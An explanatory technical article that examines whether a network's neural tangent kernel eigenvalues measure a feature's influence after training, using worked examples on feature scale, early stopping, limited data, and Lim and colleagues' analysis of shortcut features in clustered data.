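# Does the neural tangent kernel spectrum measure a feature's influence after training, and how does feature scale change the answer?

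## What does the NTK spectrum measure, and what counts as a feature's influence?

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a neural network's outputs change as gradient descent adjusts its parameters. Its eigenvalues, which make up its spectrum, rank patterns in the data by how fast the network learns them. This ranking can differ from how much the network relies on each pattern after training, because a feature with large numerical values tends to get a large eigenvalue even though the trained classifier may put a small coefficient on it.

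Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) encountered this problem in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* while building a theory of shortcut learning. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but not under changed conditions, while a core feature predicts it in both. In one of their datasets, Patched-MNIST, the task is to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A small patch appears in the corner of 95% of the training images of 0–4 and 5% of those of 5–9. The shape of the digit is the core feature and the patch is the shortcut. In the test set, half the images in each class have the patch, so it does not help predict the label.

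For linear networks on clustered data, Lim and colleagues proved that directions belonging to more populous clusters get both larger eigenvalues and larger weights, which is consistent with reading the spectrum as a measure of influence. But they noted a limitation. When clusters differ in their distance from the origin, the eigenvalue grows with that distance while the weight can shrink, which could make the spectrum a poor guide to a shortcut's influence after training. Whether a larger eigenvalue and a smaller weight conflict depends on what "influence" means, and the word has at least four reasonable meanings.

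### From gradient descent to learning speed

Write f(x) for the network's output on input x, θ for its parameters and L for the loss. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, moves the parameters according to dθ/dt = −η ∂L/∂θ, where η is the learning rate. The outputs move because the parameters do, and the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = −η Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) ∂L/∂f(xⱼ), where K(x, x′) = ∂f(x)/∂θ · ∂f(x′)/∂θ.

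The sum runs over the training examples. K is the NTK, which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced. Each of its values is the dot product of two vectors with one entry per parameter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as measuring how similarly two examples respond to a tiny parameter update. If K(x, x′) is large, a step that corrects an error on x′ also shifts the output on x, and if it is zero, the step doesn't change the output on x. When K is computed from the actual parameters of a finite network, at any stage of training, it is called the empirical NTK. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the kernel and then lists why it looks hopeless to work with: it involves a sum over every parameter, it changes during training, and it is random because the initial weights are random.

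A kernel also acts on patterns. Take any function g over inputs, multiply it by K(x, x′) and average over x′ drawn from the data. An eigenfunction φ is a pattern that comes back from this operation unchanged except for a constant factor:

average over x′ of K(x, x′) φ(x′) = λ φ(x).

The factor λ is the eigenvalue, and φ is usually scaled so that its mean square over the data is 1. On a finite sample of N inputs, the equation becomes a matrix eigenvalue problem. The N × N matrix of kernel values, divided by N, replaces the kernel, and its eigenvectors vᵢ replace the eigenfunctions. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) solved it this way for real image datasets in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*.

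The NTK spectrum is defined for a network and a data distribution together, so the same network has a different spectrum on different data, and an eigenvalue is not a property of a feature alone. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, analyzed a two-layer network with inputs on a circle. They found that the eigenfunctions oscillate faster where data are dense, and that the time needed to learn a sine wave of frequency κ grows as κ²/p*, where p* is the lowest data density on the circle.

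Now suppose that the loss is half the mean squared error and that K does not change during training. Collect the residuals, label minus output, into a vector r. The equation for the outputs turns into dr/dt = −η (K/N) r. Projecting onto the eigenvector vᵢ separates it into independent equations, one for each component rᵢ = vᵢ · r, with the solution

rᵢ(t) = exp(−ηλᵢt) rᵢ(0).

Each component of the error shrinks at its own exponential rate and takes a time of ln 2/(ηλᵢ) to halve. Jacot and colleagues computed the first three eigenvalues for 512 MNIST digits and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first corresponds to an almost constant function. At a learning rate of 1, the error along this component halves in about 15 units of time, compared with roughly 640 for the second, a 42-fold difference. They then gave networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 a target that differed from the initial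 output only along the second component. The wider the network, the more closely it followed the predicted exponential. The narrower networks converged faster than predicted, probably, they suggested, because their kernels grow during training.

Under this formula, the output along vᵢ tends to vᵢ · y for every positive eigenvalue λᵢ, where y is the vector of labels. The labels therefore determine how much the network eventually learns along vᵢ, and λᵢ affects only how quickly. If λᵢ is zero, the network never learns that component. So the spectrum primarily measures learning speed, and any link to influence after convergence needs a further argument.

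### When the kernel stays fixed

The exponential law depends on K being constant. Jacot and colleagues proved that for squared error, K becomes constant as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide. Individual parameters then move so little that the gradients ∂f/∂θ hardly change, and the network behaves like a linear function of its parameters. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called this regime "lazy". They showed that almost any differentiable model trains lazily if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant, so width is not the root cause. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) found that in very wide lazy networks, each hidden neuron barely moves but the combined change across the layer does not vanish.

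The loss function also affects whether the kernel stays fixed. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a network can always lower its loss on correctly classified examples by making its outputs larger, so the parameters never converge. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that, at any finite width, the empirical NTK then drifts away from the fixed one as training time goes to infinity. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wide classifier's kernel stays nearly constant if either a penalty keeps the parameters near their starting values or every class has a positive target probability. Label smoothing meets the second condition by setting the correct class's target slightly below 1 and dividing the rest among the other classes.

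Ordinary networks are mostly not lazy. Chizat and colleagues forced a widened ResNet, a standard image classifier, into the lazy regime on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, and its test accuracy fell from 91.0% to 56.7%. The comparison is a little unfair because the lazy network reached only 55.0% on its own training data. They attribute such failures to fit to poor conditioning, which in the terms above means that many eigenvalues are too small for their components to be learned in the time available. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) provides more direct evidence. It tracked the kernel through the training of ResNets and other convolutional networks and found that the kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then more slowly but steadily.

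Later work supports this. *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (2026) reports that the kernel of a convolutional network rotates more during training as depth grows relative to width, even when the kernel varies little between random initializations. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that both parameters and internal representations are far from their starting values after 5,000 steps of language-model pretraining. For most networks in use, then, the exponential law with the initial eigenvalues is an idealization. These results don't settle whether the kernel measured after training is a better guide to the features in use.

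### Linear networks: eigenvalues as second moments

The connection with feature size is easiest to see in a model with no hidden layers, f(x) = w · x. The gradient of the output with respect to w is simply x, so K(x, x′) = x · x′. Adding linear layers changes less than one might expect. For a two-layer linear network f(x) = aᵀWx, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, give the kernel as

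K(x, x′) = xᵀWᵀWx′ + |a|² x · x′.

The second term is already a multiple of the dot product. In the first, when W is random and very wide, WᵀW is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so this term is a multiple of the dot product too. Lim and colleagues rely on the general version, in which the infinite-width kernel of a linear network is proportional to x · x′ with a factor that depends on the number of layers. (The WᵀW term can also change shape in training, which is how even a linear network with small initial weights leaves the lazy regime.)

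For a linear pattern φ(x) = v · x, the eigenfunction equation involves the average of (x · x′)(v · x′) over x′. This average equals x · (Mv), where M is the data's second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ. So v · x is an eigenfunction exactly when v is an eigenvector of M. If v has unit length, the eigenvalue is the mean square of v · x, the data's component along v. If a feature is uncorrelated with the others, scaling it by c multiplies its eigenvalue by c², so doubling its size makes the network learn it four times as fast.

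That statement depends on the features being uncorrelated. Lim and colleagues define a feature as an eigenfunction of the kernel, but the word more naturally means a property of the input that a classifier can use, such as a patch, a background or a length, and these properties are not always eigenfunctions. Suppose that two features each take the values ±1 and have a correlation of 0.8. The eigenvalues of M are then 1.8 and 0.2, and they belong to the sum and the difference of the features, so neither feature has its own eigenvalue. A shortcut and a core feature will usually be correlated, because both track the label in the training data.

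### Four measures of influence

A small classifier with two independent input features shows how far measures of influence can diverge. Feature A is an object's length relative to the average, either +4 cm or −4 cm. Feature B is a score of +1 or −1. The label is also +1 or −1, and its average given both features is 0.6a + 0.3b, where a and b are the signs of A and B. This means A's sign agrees with the label 80% of the time and B's sign 65% of the time. A linear network trained to convergence with squared error outputs exactly 0.6a + 0.3b.

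The weight is the coefficient on a feature's unit-length direction in the trained function. It is 0.6/4 = 0.15 for A and 0.3 for B. Lim and colleagues use this measure, although they sometimes call it a contribution. "Contribution" is a better name for the weight times the feature's typical size (its root mean square), which measures how far the feature moves the output on ordinary inputs. This is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B.

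Output share is the fraction of the output's mean square that comes from one eigenfunction. Canatar and colleagues use the same kind of fraction for the target function to describe how well a task suits a kernel; output share applies it to the function the network has learned. In this example, the features are uncorrelated and each coincides with an eigenfunction, so a feature's share is its squared contribution divided by the total, which gives 0.36/0.45 = 80% for A and 20% for B. If the features were correlated, the shares would belong to mixtures of A and B.

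Finally, interventional effect is the change in the output or the decision when one feature changes and everything else stays fixed. Flipping A changes the output by 1.2, and flipping B changes it by 0.6. The sign of 0.6a + 0.3b is always the sign of a, so flipping A reverses every decision and flipping B reverses none.

| | A, in centimetres | A, in metres | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 16 | 0.0016 | 1 |
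| Weight | 0.15 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Contribution | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Output share | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Output change when flipped | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Decisions reversed when flipped | all | all | none |

When A is measured in centimetres, it has sixteen times B's eigenvalue but half its weight. B is more influential by weight, but A is more influential by every other measure. B contributes a fifth of the output and never decides a case. A small weight on a large feature therefore doesn't mean that the classifier neglects it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) makes a related point about linear regression with more coefficients than data points. Gradient descent started from zero finds the solution with the smallest coefficients, so it favours features with large values because they need only small coefficients.

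Even so, the eigenvalue does not measure a feature's influence. With A in metres, its eigenvalue falls far below B's and its weight rises to fifty times B's, but the converged classifier makes the same predictions as before. Only the learning time differs, and it is 10,000 times longer at the same learning rate. If training stops early, the two versions of the network will have learned quite different things.

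### Signal scaling and unit change

A unit change, such as going from metres to centimetres, multiplies a feature's signal and noise by the same constant. Signal scaling instead enlarges the part of the feature that carries the label and leaves the noise unchanged.

In a simple example, a patch has brightness +1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. If the classes are equally common, a classifier that reads only the patch gets about 16% of images wrong. The feature's mean square is 1 + 1 = 2. If the patch is three times as bright and the noise is unchanged, the mean square rises to 9 + 1 = 10 and the error rate drops to about 0.1%. If instead the recorded brightness of the original patch, including the noise, is multiplied by three, the mean square rises to 18 but the error rate stays at 16%. In this case, the rescaled patch has a larger eigenvalue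 than the brighter patch, even though it is less informative.

Experiments on feature scale often involve signal scaling, or something close to it. Lim and colleagues enlarged the patch in Patched-MNIST from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, which strengthens the signal without changing the rest of the image, and found that the shortcut labelling aligned more closely with the kernel's top eigenvectors. Dividing every feature by its standard deviation, a common step in preparing data, would undo a change of units but preserve the brighter patch's advantage, because the ratio of signal to noise would stay at three.

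## What do the eigenvalues still determine once training has converged?

Under squared error with a fixed kernel, a pattern's eigenvalue affects how much of the pattern a converged network has learned, while the labels determine how large a role the pattern plays in the output. With unlimited data and training time, the size of a positive eigenvalue makes no difference to the result. Early stopping, a penalty on the parameters or a shortage of data creates something like a soft threshold for the eigenvalue. The network learns patterns well above the threshold almost completely and patterns well below it hardly at all. Influence is therefore not proportional to the eigenvalue, because doubling an eigenvalue that is already far above the threshold changes almost nothing.

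### Complete training

If a network's outputs start at zero and all N eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are positive, the exponential law implies that the network ends up reproducing every training label exactly. Its final outputs on the training set therefore don't depend on how large the eigenvalues are.

New inputs are less simple. Lim and colleagues write the converged output as a sum over eigenvectors. In the notation used so far, where λᵢ is an eigenvalue of K/N and vᵢⱼ is the entry of vᵢ for training example j, the sum is

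f(x) = Σᵢ (vᵢ · y) / (Nλᵢ) × Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) vᵢⱼ.

The inner sum contains a factor that offsets the division by λᵢ, which on its own would favour small eigenvalues. When x is a training input, the inner sum equals Nλᵢ times the entry of vᵢ for that input, so λᵢ cancels exactly. When x is new, the inner sum is only an estimate, from N examples, of the average that defines an eigenfunction, so the cancellation is only as accurate as the estimate. Any effect the eigenvalues still have on a fully trained network comes from the error in that estimate.

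With unlimited data the estimate is perfect, and the converged function is

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ φᵢ(x), where cᵢ = average over x of y(x) φᵢ(x).

The sum over the eigenfunctions with positive eigenvalues is the projection of the label onto those eigenfunctions, and its coefficients contain no λ. In the earlier example with length and score, the coefficients are 0.6 and 0.3 whether the eigenvalue for length is 16 or 0.0016. The output shares follow from these coefficients, so they don't depend on the eigenvalues either.

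Patterns with an eigenvalue of zero stay unlearned even with unlimited data. For example, the kernel x · x′ of a linear network has a zero eigenvalue for the product of two independent ±1 features, so the network never learns a label that equals this product. Canatar and colleagues show that, with limited data, the unlearnable part also does harm by acting like noise in the labels.

Scale can also change the output shares without changing the function. For example, let a and b be the earlier pair of ±1 features with a correlation of 0.8, and let the label's average be 0.6a + 0.3b. At equal scale, the output shares of their sum and difference are 98.8% and 1.2%. If a is ten times larger, the top eigenfunction becomes almost a alone, and the shares become about 96% and 4%. The converged function is still 0.6a + 0.3b, and the shares differ because they now describe different patterns.

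For linear networks, this result holds even if the kernel changes during training. Lim and colleagues note that the function with the lowest squared error over the whole data distribution is the same whatever path training takes to reach it. The result requires squared error, because under cross-entropy the outputs can keep growing and may have no final value to compare.

### Early stopping and penalties on the parameters

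If training on unlimited data stops at time t, the exponential law gives a coefficient on φᵢ of cᵢ(1 − exp(−ηλᵢt)). While ηλᵢt is small, this is close to cᵢηλᵢt, so very early in training the eigenvalue really is a proportional measure of how much the network has learned. That soon stops being true. Take two features with eigenvalues of 1.15 and 0.35, a ratio of 3.3:

| Learning rate × time | Learned of the first feature | Learned of the second feature | Ratio |
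|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 3.4% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 68% | 30% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 100% | 97% | 1.03 |

A ridge penalty has a similar effect. It adds δ times the sum of squared parameters to the sum of squared errors, which makes large parameters costly. For a model that is linear in its parameters and starts from zero, this is ordinary weight decay. For a lazy network, the equivalent penalty is on the distance of the parameters from their starting values. If δ grows in step with the amount of data, so that the ridge per example ρ = δ/N stays constant, then the learned fraction of φᵢ under unlimited data is

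λᵢ / (λᵢ + ρ).

A pattern with a small eigenvalue needs large parameters to produce a given output, so the penalty shrinks it more. The penalty halves a pattern when its eigenvalue λᵢ equals ρ.

In the review *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that stopping training at a time proportional to 1/ρ gives the same rate of improvement with more data as a ridge of ρ, except that ridge regression is limited in how well it can exploit very smooth targets. The two methods still differ in how much of each pattern they learn, and early stopping learns patterns with large eigenvalues more completely. With ηt = 1/ρ, a pattern whose eigenvalue is a tenth of ρ is 9.5% learned under early stopping and 9.1% under ridge. At an eigenvalue equal to ρ, the figures are 63% and 50%, and at ten times ρ they are above 99.99% and 91%.

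### Limited data

Even without early stopping or a ridge, a network that has fitted all its training labels may have learned only part of a pattern. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated the expected test error separately for each eigenfunction. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, put the theory into a simpler form. Averaged over random training sets, the learned coefficient on φᵢ is cᵢ times a learned fraction

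Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ),

where the constant κ is the positive solution of

Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = N.

The learned fraction has the same form as the ridge factor, with κ in place of ρ. A shortage of data therefore has the same average effect on the coefficients as an extra ridge, even when training includes no explicit ridge.

The equation for κ relies on an exact conservation law that Simon and colleagues proved. Without a ridge, the learned fractions of all eigenfunctions add up to N, the number of training examples. To see why, suppose the label is φᵢ itself. The converged network is then f(x) = Σⱼₖ K(x, xⱼ) (K⁻¹)ⱼₖ φᵢ(xₖ), and the learned fraction of φᵢ is the average of φᵢ(x)f(x) over new inputs. By the eigenfunction equation, the average of φᵢ(x)K(x, xⱼ) is λᵢφᵢ(xⱼ). Since Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(xⱼ)φᵢ(xₖ) = K(xⱼ, xₖ), summing the learned fractions over all i gives the trace of K⁻¹K, which is N.

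With a hundred training examples and no ridge, the learned fractions therefore add up to 100, however the kernel divides that total among the patterns. Raising one eigenvalue can only increase that pattern's fraction and reduce those of the others. A ridge lowers the total by δ/κ.

The formula for each Lᵢ is approximate because Simon and colleagues treat the eigenfunctions' values on the training examples as independent Gaussian numbers. Under this assumption, the learned fraction is λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), with the same κ for every pattern, and the conservation law then determines κ. In *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator* (2020), Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues used random matrix theory to derive an equivalent equation and named the constant the "Signal Capture Threshold". They also proved that it lies between ρ and ρ + (Σᵢ λᵢ)/N, so it falls to ρ as the amount of data goes to infinity.

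### A worked example

Suppose that a kernel has 1,002 positive eigenvalues. Two belong to features that help predict the label, with eigenvalues of 1.15 and 0.35. The other 1,000 belong to background patterns unrelated to the label, each with an eigenvalue of 0.01. There are 100 training examples and no ridge, so κ must satisfy

1,000 × 0.01/(0.01 + κ) + 1.15/(1.15 + κ) + 0.35/(0.35 + κ) = 100.

The solution is κ ≈ 0.092, which is below the upper bound of Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues, 11.5/100 = 0.115. The learned fractions are 0.93 for the first feature, 0.79 for the second and 0.098 for each background pattern. As a check, these fractions add up to the budget of 100, with 98.3 from the background patterns and 1.7 from the two features. The first feature has 3.3 times the eigenvalue of the second, but its learned fraction is only 1.17 times as large.

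Now change the units of the second feature and leave the first feature and the background as they were.

| Size of the second feature | Its eigenvalue | Its learned fraction |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 0.0043 | 0.05 |
| One third | 0.039 | 0.30 |
| Original | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Three times | 3.15 | 0.97 |
| Nine times | 28.35 | 0.997 |

Each threefold increase in a feature's size multiplies its eigenvalue by nine. Near the threshold, this matters a lot, and shrinking the feature to a third of its size cuts its learned fraction from 0.79 to 0.30. Enlarging it from three to nine times its original size, however, adds less than 0.03. The threshold is soft because moving a learned fraction from 10% to 90% requires an 81-fold increase in eigenvalue, or a ninefold increase in size.

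A unit change matters here because there are fewer examples than patterns. It made no difference to the converged classifier in the length and score example, where the data were unlimited. With 500 examples instead of 100, κ falls to about 0.010 and the feature at one third of its size reaches a learned fraction of 0.79, so five times as much data makes up for a threefold reduction in size. Once there are as many examples as patterns (1,002), κ reaches zero and the eigenvalues no longer affect the average result.

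A network can fit all its training labels and still learn only 79% of a feature. On the 100 training inputs, a mixture of the other patterns can match the missing 21%, but that mixture doesn't match it on new inputs. Simon and colleagues show that when the label is a pattern with a small enough eigenvalue, the first few training examples raise the test error, because the network fits them with other patterns that are easier to learn. In the worked example, the feature at one third of its size has an eigenvalue this small.

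A feature's influence depends on the labels as well as on the fraction learned. Suppose the two features matter equally to the label, with cᵢ = 0.5 for each, and the rest of the label is noise with variance 0.5. At the features' original sizes, the average learned coefficients are 0.46 and 0.40. Shrinking the second feature to a third of its size leaves the first coefficient at 0.46 but lowers the second to 0.15. The second feature then contributes less than half as much as before, although it is just as informative about the label.

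These coefficients are averages over possible training sets. Simon and colleagues also give the variance of each one, which is the test error times Lᵢ²/N. At the original sizes, the test error is about 0.58, so the standard deviation across training sets is about 0.07 for the first coefficient and about 0.06 for the second. The background coefficients average zero but also vary. Each is tiny, but together the 1,000 of them account for about 13% of the output's mean square, none of which helps prediction. Someone who looked only at the largest eigenvalues would miss this part.

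Canatar and Pehlevan's *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* uses a simpler rule, that N examples are enough to learn the patterns with eigenvalues above about 1/N. In this example, that rule would put the threshold at 0.01, a ninth of its actual value. The rule assumes that the eigenvalues drop steeply on both sides of the threshold, but here many patterns share the same eigenvalue, and fitting them uses up most of the data. The threshold depends on the whole spectrum, so a feature's eigenvalue means little without the others.

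When training stops early on limited data, the tighter limit dominates. Simon and colleagues treated early stopping as a ridge and found that, for spectra that decay as a power law, κ is roughly 1/(ηt) early in training and later levels off at a value set by the amount of data. This would explain why networks trained on different amounts of data have nearly the same test error for a while and only later diverge, as Nakkiran and colleagues observed in 2020. Simon and colleagues reproduced the effect with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and with kernel regression on MNIST. In the kernel regression, the curves separated at about the predicted point. Longer training therefore removes the influence of the eigenvalues only up to a point, and removing more of it requires more data.

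### How well the prediction holds

Experiments support the formula for wide networks trained with squared error. Bordelon and colleagues trained networks on targets made of patterns of a single frequency. A four-layer network with 500 units per hidden layer could learn patterns of degree 2 only after about 200 examples, and could not learn patterns of degree 4 at any sample size tested, both as predicted. Simon and colleagues measured learned fractions directly in networks with four hidden layers. Their measurements agreed well with the formula on artificial data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the agreement held in networks as narrow as 20 units. When they plotted learned fraction against the logarithm of the eigenvalue, results from different tasks and amounts of data followed the same S-shaped curve, which shifted towards smaller eigenvalues as they added data.

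Another experiment shows that the eigenvalues alone do not determine how fast the error falls. Canatar and colleagues compared two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The NTK's eigenvalues were very similar on the two datasets, but the error fell much faster for 0s and 1s because the coefficients cᵢ differed. The labels for 0s and 1s were concentrated on the top eigenfunctions, while those for 8s and 9s were more spread out.

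*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) tested the theory on the larger image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues from the variances of the data without computing the kernel matrix. In their approximation, the eigenvalue of a degree-k pattern in a single feature is proportional to the feature's variance to the power k. Shrinking a feature threefold thus divides the eigenvalue of its linear pattern by 9 and that of its quadratic pattern by 81, so the quadratic pattern can drop below the threshold while the linear one stays above it. The predicted learning curves matched the measured ones well. The approximation worked less well on simpler data such as MNIST and tabular data, whose distributions are further from Gaussian. It also worked less well for ReLU networks' kernels when the data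 had few effective dimensions.

The learned-fraction theory can also fail in low dimensions. In *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022) studied a classification task on a line, where the data thin out towards the boundary between the classes. They used almost no ridge and the Laplace kernel, which decays exponentially with the distance between inputs. When the data density is proportional to the distance from the boundary, the theory predicts that 100 times as much data will cut the error about 460-fold, but the true reduction is 100-fold. The error depends on the two training points nearest the boundary, and their positions vary too much between training sets for an average to describe them. A large enough ridge or a very high input dimension restores the agreement. This failure is particularly relevant to influence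 because it occurs at the decision boundary, where a small change in the output can reverse a decision.

Outside the lazy regime, the eigenvalues seem to predict the order of learning better than the exact rates. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks whose kernels changed substantially during training, using one polynomial pattern at a time as the target. Patterns with larger eigenvalues were still learned faster, but training time grew as 1/√λ instead of 1/λ. With that scaling, a 42-fold gap in eigenvalue, like the one between the first and second MNIST components in the original NTK experiment, would mean only a 6.5-fold gap in training time. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, found that a changing kernel can also nearly double the exponent of the power law by which error falls with training time, though only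 on tasks that are hard for the initial kernel.

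## Why does a larger feature get a larger eigenvalue but sometimes a smaller weight?

For a linear network trained with squared error, a feature's eigenvalue is its mean square, and its weight is the average of the feature times the label, divided by its mean square. If the part of a feature that carries the label doubles in size, the numerator doubles but the denominator can grow up to fourfold, so the weight can rise at first but falls beyond a certain size. In the setting that Lim and colleagues analyzed, however, the distance a feature moves the output at the centre of its own clusters always rises with its eigenvalue, even when its weight falls.

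### The eigenvalues of clustered data

Lim and colleagues model the training data as a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Cluster k holds a share πₖ of the data and has centre μₖ and variance σₖ² in every direction. All examples in a cluster have the same label, +1 or −1. The shortcut agrees with the label in the clusters that hold most of the data and conflicts with it in the others. They chose this model because two-dimensional maps of two image datasets, Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds) and Colored-MNIST (digits whose colour tracks the label), show the images grouped by the shortcut.

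The eigenfunctions of a linear network come from the eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix M, the average of xxᵀ. To find M, write an input from cluster k as its centre plus noise, x = μₖ + ε. The product xxᵀ then contains μₖμₖᵀ, two cross terms and εεᵀ. The cross terms average to zero because the noise does, and εεᵀ averages to σₖ² times the identity matrix I. Averaging over the clusters gives

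M = sI + Σₖ πₖ μₖμₖᵀ, where s = Σₖ πₖσₖ² is the average noise variance.

Adding a multiple of I to a matrix raises all its eigenvalues by the same amount and does not change its eigenvectors. So if v is a unit-length eigenvector of Σₖ πₖμₖμₖᵀ with eigenvalue a, then v · x is an eigenfunction of the kernel with eigenvalue s + a. A direction perpendicular to every centre has a = 0 and contains only noise, so its eigenvalue is s. This is their Proposition 3.1.

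The formula is simplest when the centres lie at right angles to each other as seen from the origin. Each centre's own direction is then an eigenvector. For a cluster with share π whose centre is at distance m from the origin, the matrix πμμᵀ multiplies that direction by πm², so

λ = s + πm².

In this formula, the eigenvalue is proportional to a cluster's share of the data and to the square of its distance. A cluster with 1% of the data at distance 10 therefore has the same eigenvalue as one with 4% at distance 5.

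### The weight after training

Proposition 3.2 gives the weights of the linear function with the lowest mean squared error over the whole distribution, which is what a linear network converges to with unlimited data. Write the function as f(x) = Σₖ wₖ(vₖ · x), with one term for each eigenvector. At the minimum, the derivative of the error with respect to each weight wⱼ is zero, which means that

Σₖ wₖ × average of (vⱼ · x)(vₖ · x) = average of y(vⱼ · x).

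The average on the left equals vⱼᵀMvₖ. It is zero when j and k differ, because M's eigenvectors are orthogonal, and it equals λⱼ when they are the same. The equations therefore separate, and each weight is

wⱼ = (average of y(vⱼ · x)) / λⱼ.

Noise drops out of the numerator, because the label is the same throughout a cluster and the noise averages to zero there. What remains is a sum over clusters of the label times the share times μ · vⱼ. With centres at right angles, only one cluster contributes to each sum, and the size of its weight is

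w = πm / (s + πm²).

The weight has the same sign as the cluster's label, which is +1 or −1. Lim and colleagues present the numerator as an approximation because they treat the label as a function of position, and neighbouring clusters can overlap. The numerator is exact if each example takes its label from its cluster. These formulas apply to squared error, though a corollary extends the ratios between weights to cross-entropy with a very strong penalty on large outputs.

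Increasing a cluster's share increases both the eigenvalue and the weight. With m = 1 and s = 0.25, raising the share from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the eigenvalue from 0.35 to 1.15 and the weight from 0.286 to 0.783.

Lim and colleagues note as a limitation that the eigenvalue rises with the distance m while the weight "scales inversely" with it. They therefore restrict their claims to clusters whose centres are at comparable distances from the origin, as they would be after normalization. If a populous cluster's centre is instead very close to the origin, they add, its direction may no longer have the largest eigenvalue but still have more influence on the decision boundary.

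Comparable distances alone don't guarantee that the rankings agree. Suppose there are two clusters with opposite labels, each with half the data, and their centres are at distance 1 and separated by an angle of 20 degrees. The eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the two centres. With s = 0.25, their eigenvalues are 1.22 and 0.28. The weight on the sum is zero, because both classes have the same average in that direction, and the weight on the difference is 0.62. The network therefore doesn't use the top eigenfunction's direction, even though it learns that direction fastest. Lim and colleagues point out that when a shortcut cluster lies close to a conflicting cluster with the opposite label, the directions that separate them have small eigenvalues and take longer to learn. The agreement between share, eigenvalue and weight therefore requires the right-angle assumption as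 well as comparable distances.

### Noise works like a penalty on the weights

Without noise (s = 0), the formula reduces to w = 1/m for any positive share, so the share has no effect on the weight. The network can fit every cluster exactly by choosing each weight so that the output at the centre is +1 or −1. It doesn't have to give up accuracy on one cluster to fit another, so the number of examples in each cluster doesn't matter.

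Noise forces a compromise. For centres at right angles, with each weight taken as a positive size, the mean squared error works out to

Σₖ πₖ(1 − wₖmₖ)² + s Σₖ wₖ².

The first sum measures how far the output at each centre falls short of its label, weighted by the cluster's share. The second sum appears because a larger weight also passes more noise into the output, and it has exactly the form of a ridge penalty of strength s. Minimizing the total over each weight again gives πm/(s + πm²).

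Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding a little noise to a network's inputs during training has approximately the same effect as penalizing the squared derivatives of its output with respect to those inputs. The noise variance sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear network the equivalence is exact for any amount of noise, because the derivatives are the weights themselves and the higher-order terms vanish. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, describes the same method in regression, where replacing each data point with many randomly perturbed copies, all with the original response, gives approximately the ridge solution. The output at a cluster's centre is the fraction πm²/(πm² + s) of its label, which has the same form as the ridge factor λ/(λ + ρ), with πm² in place of λ and s in place of ρ.

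Unlike shrinkage caused by too little data, this shrinkage remains even with unlimited data and training time. More examples lower the learning threshold κ but don't remove noise in the inputs, so the weight still depends on the share.

It also matters which clusters are noisy. Let σ² be the noise variance in a feature's own cluster and τ² the average noise variance in all the others. Dividing the top and bottom of the weight formula by π gives

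w = m / (m² + σ² + τ²(1 − π)/π).

The share now appears only next to τ². If the other clusters have no noise, the weight doesn't depend on the share, however noisy the feature's own cluster is. Examples in the other clusters have only noise along this feature's direction, so any weight on it makes their outputs less accurate. When the feature's own cluster has a larger share, there are fewer of these examples, so the best compromise gives the feature more weight.

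Lim and colleagues tested the role of noise by training a two-layer ReLU network on two-dimensional data. The network had to separate four clusters by label, with the shortcut clusters on the horizontal axis. They varied the noise and the share of data in the horizontal clusters. With substantial noise, increasing that share tilted the decision boundary, so the horizontal coordinate had more influence on the classification. With very little noise, the boundary depended only on the positions of the clusters, so increasing the share did not move it.

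The linear formulas predict the same pattern. With all centres at distance 1, a share of 0.9 on the horizontal axis and a noise variance of s = 0.25, the horizontal weight is 2.7 times the vertical one, and the boundary is 20 degrees from vertical. Cutting s to 0.0025 reduces the ratio to 1.02 and puts the boundary at 44 degrees, close to the 45 degrees that equal shares would give. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the result about shares and noise extends to a nonlinear network. Lim and colleagues conclude that methods for removing shortcut bias need to take the variance within groups into account.

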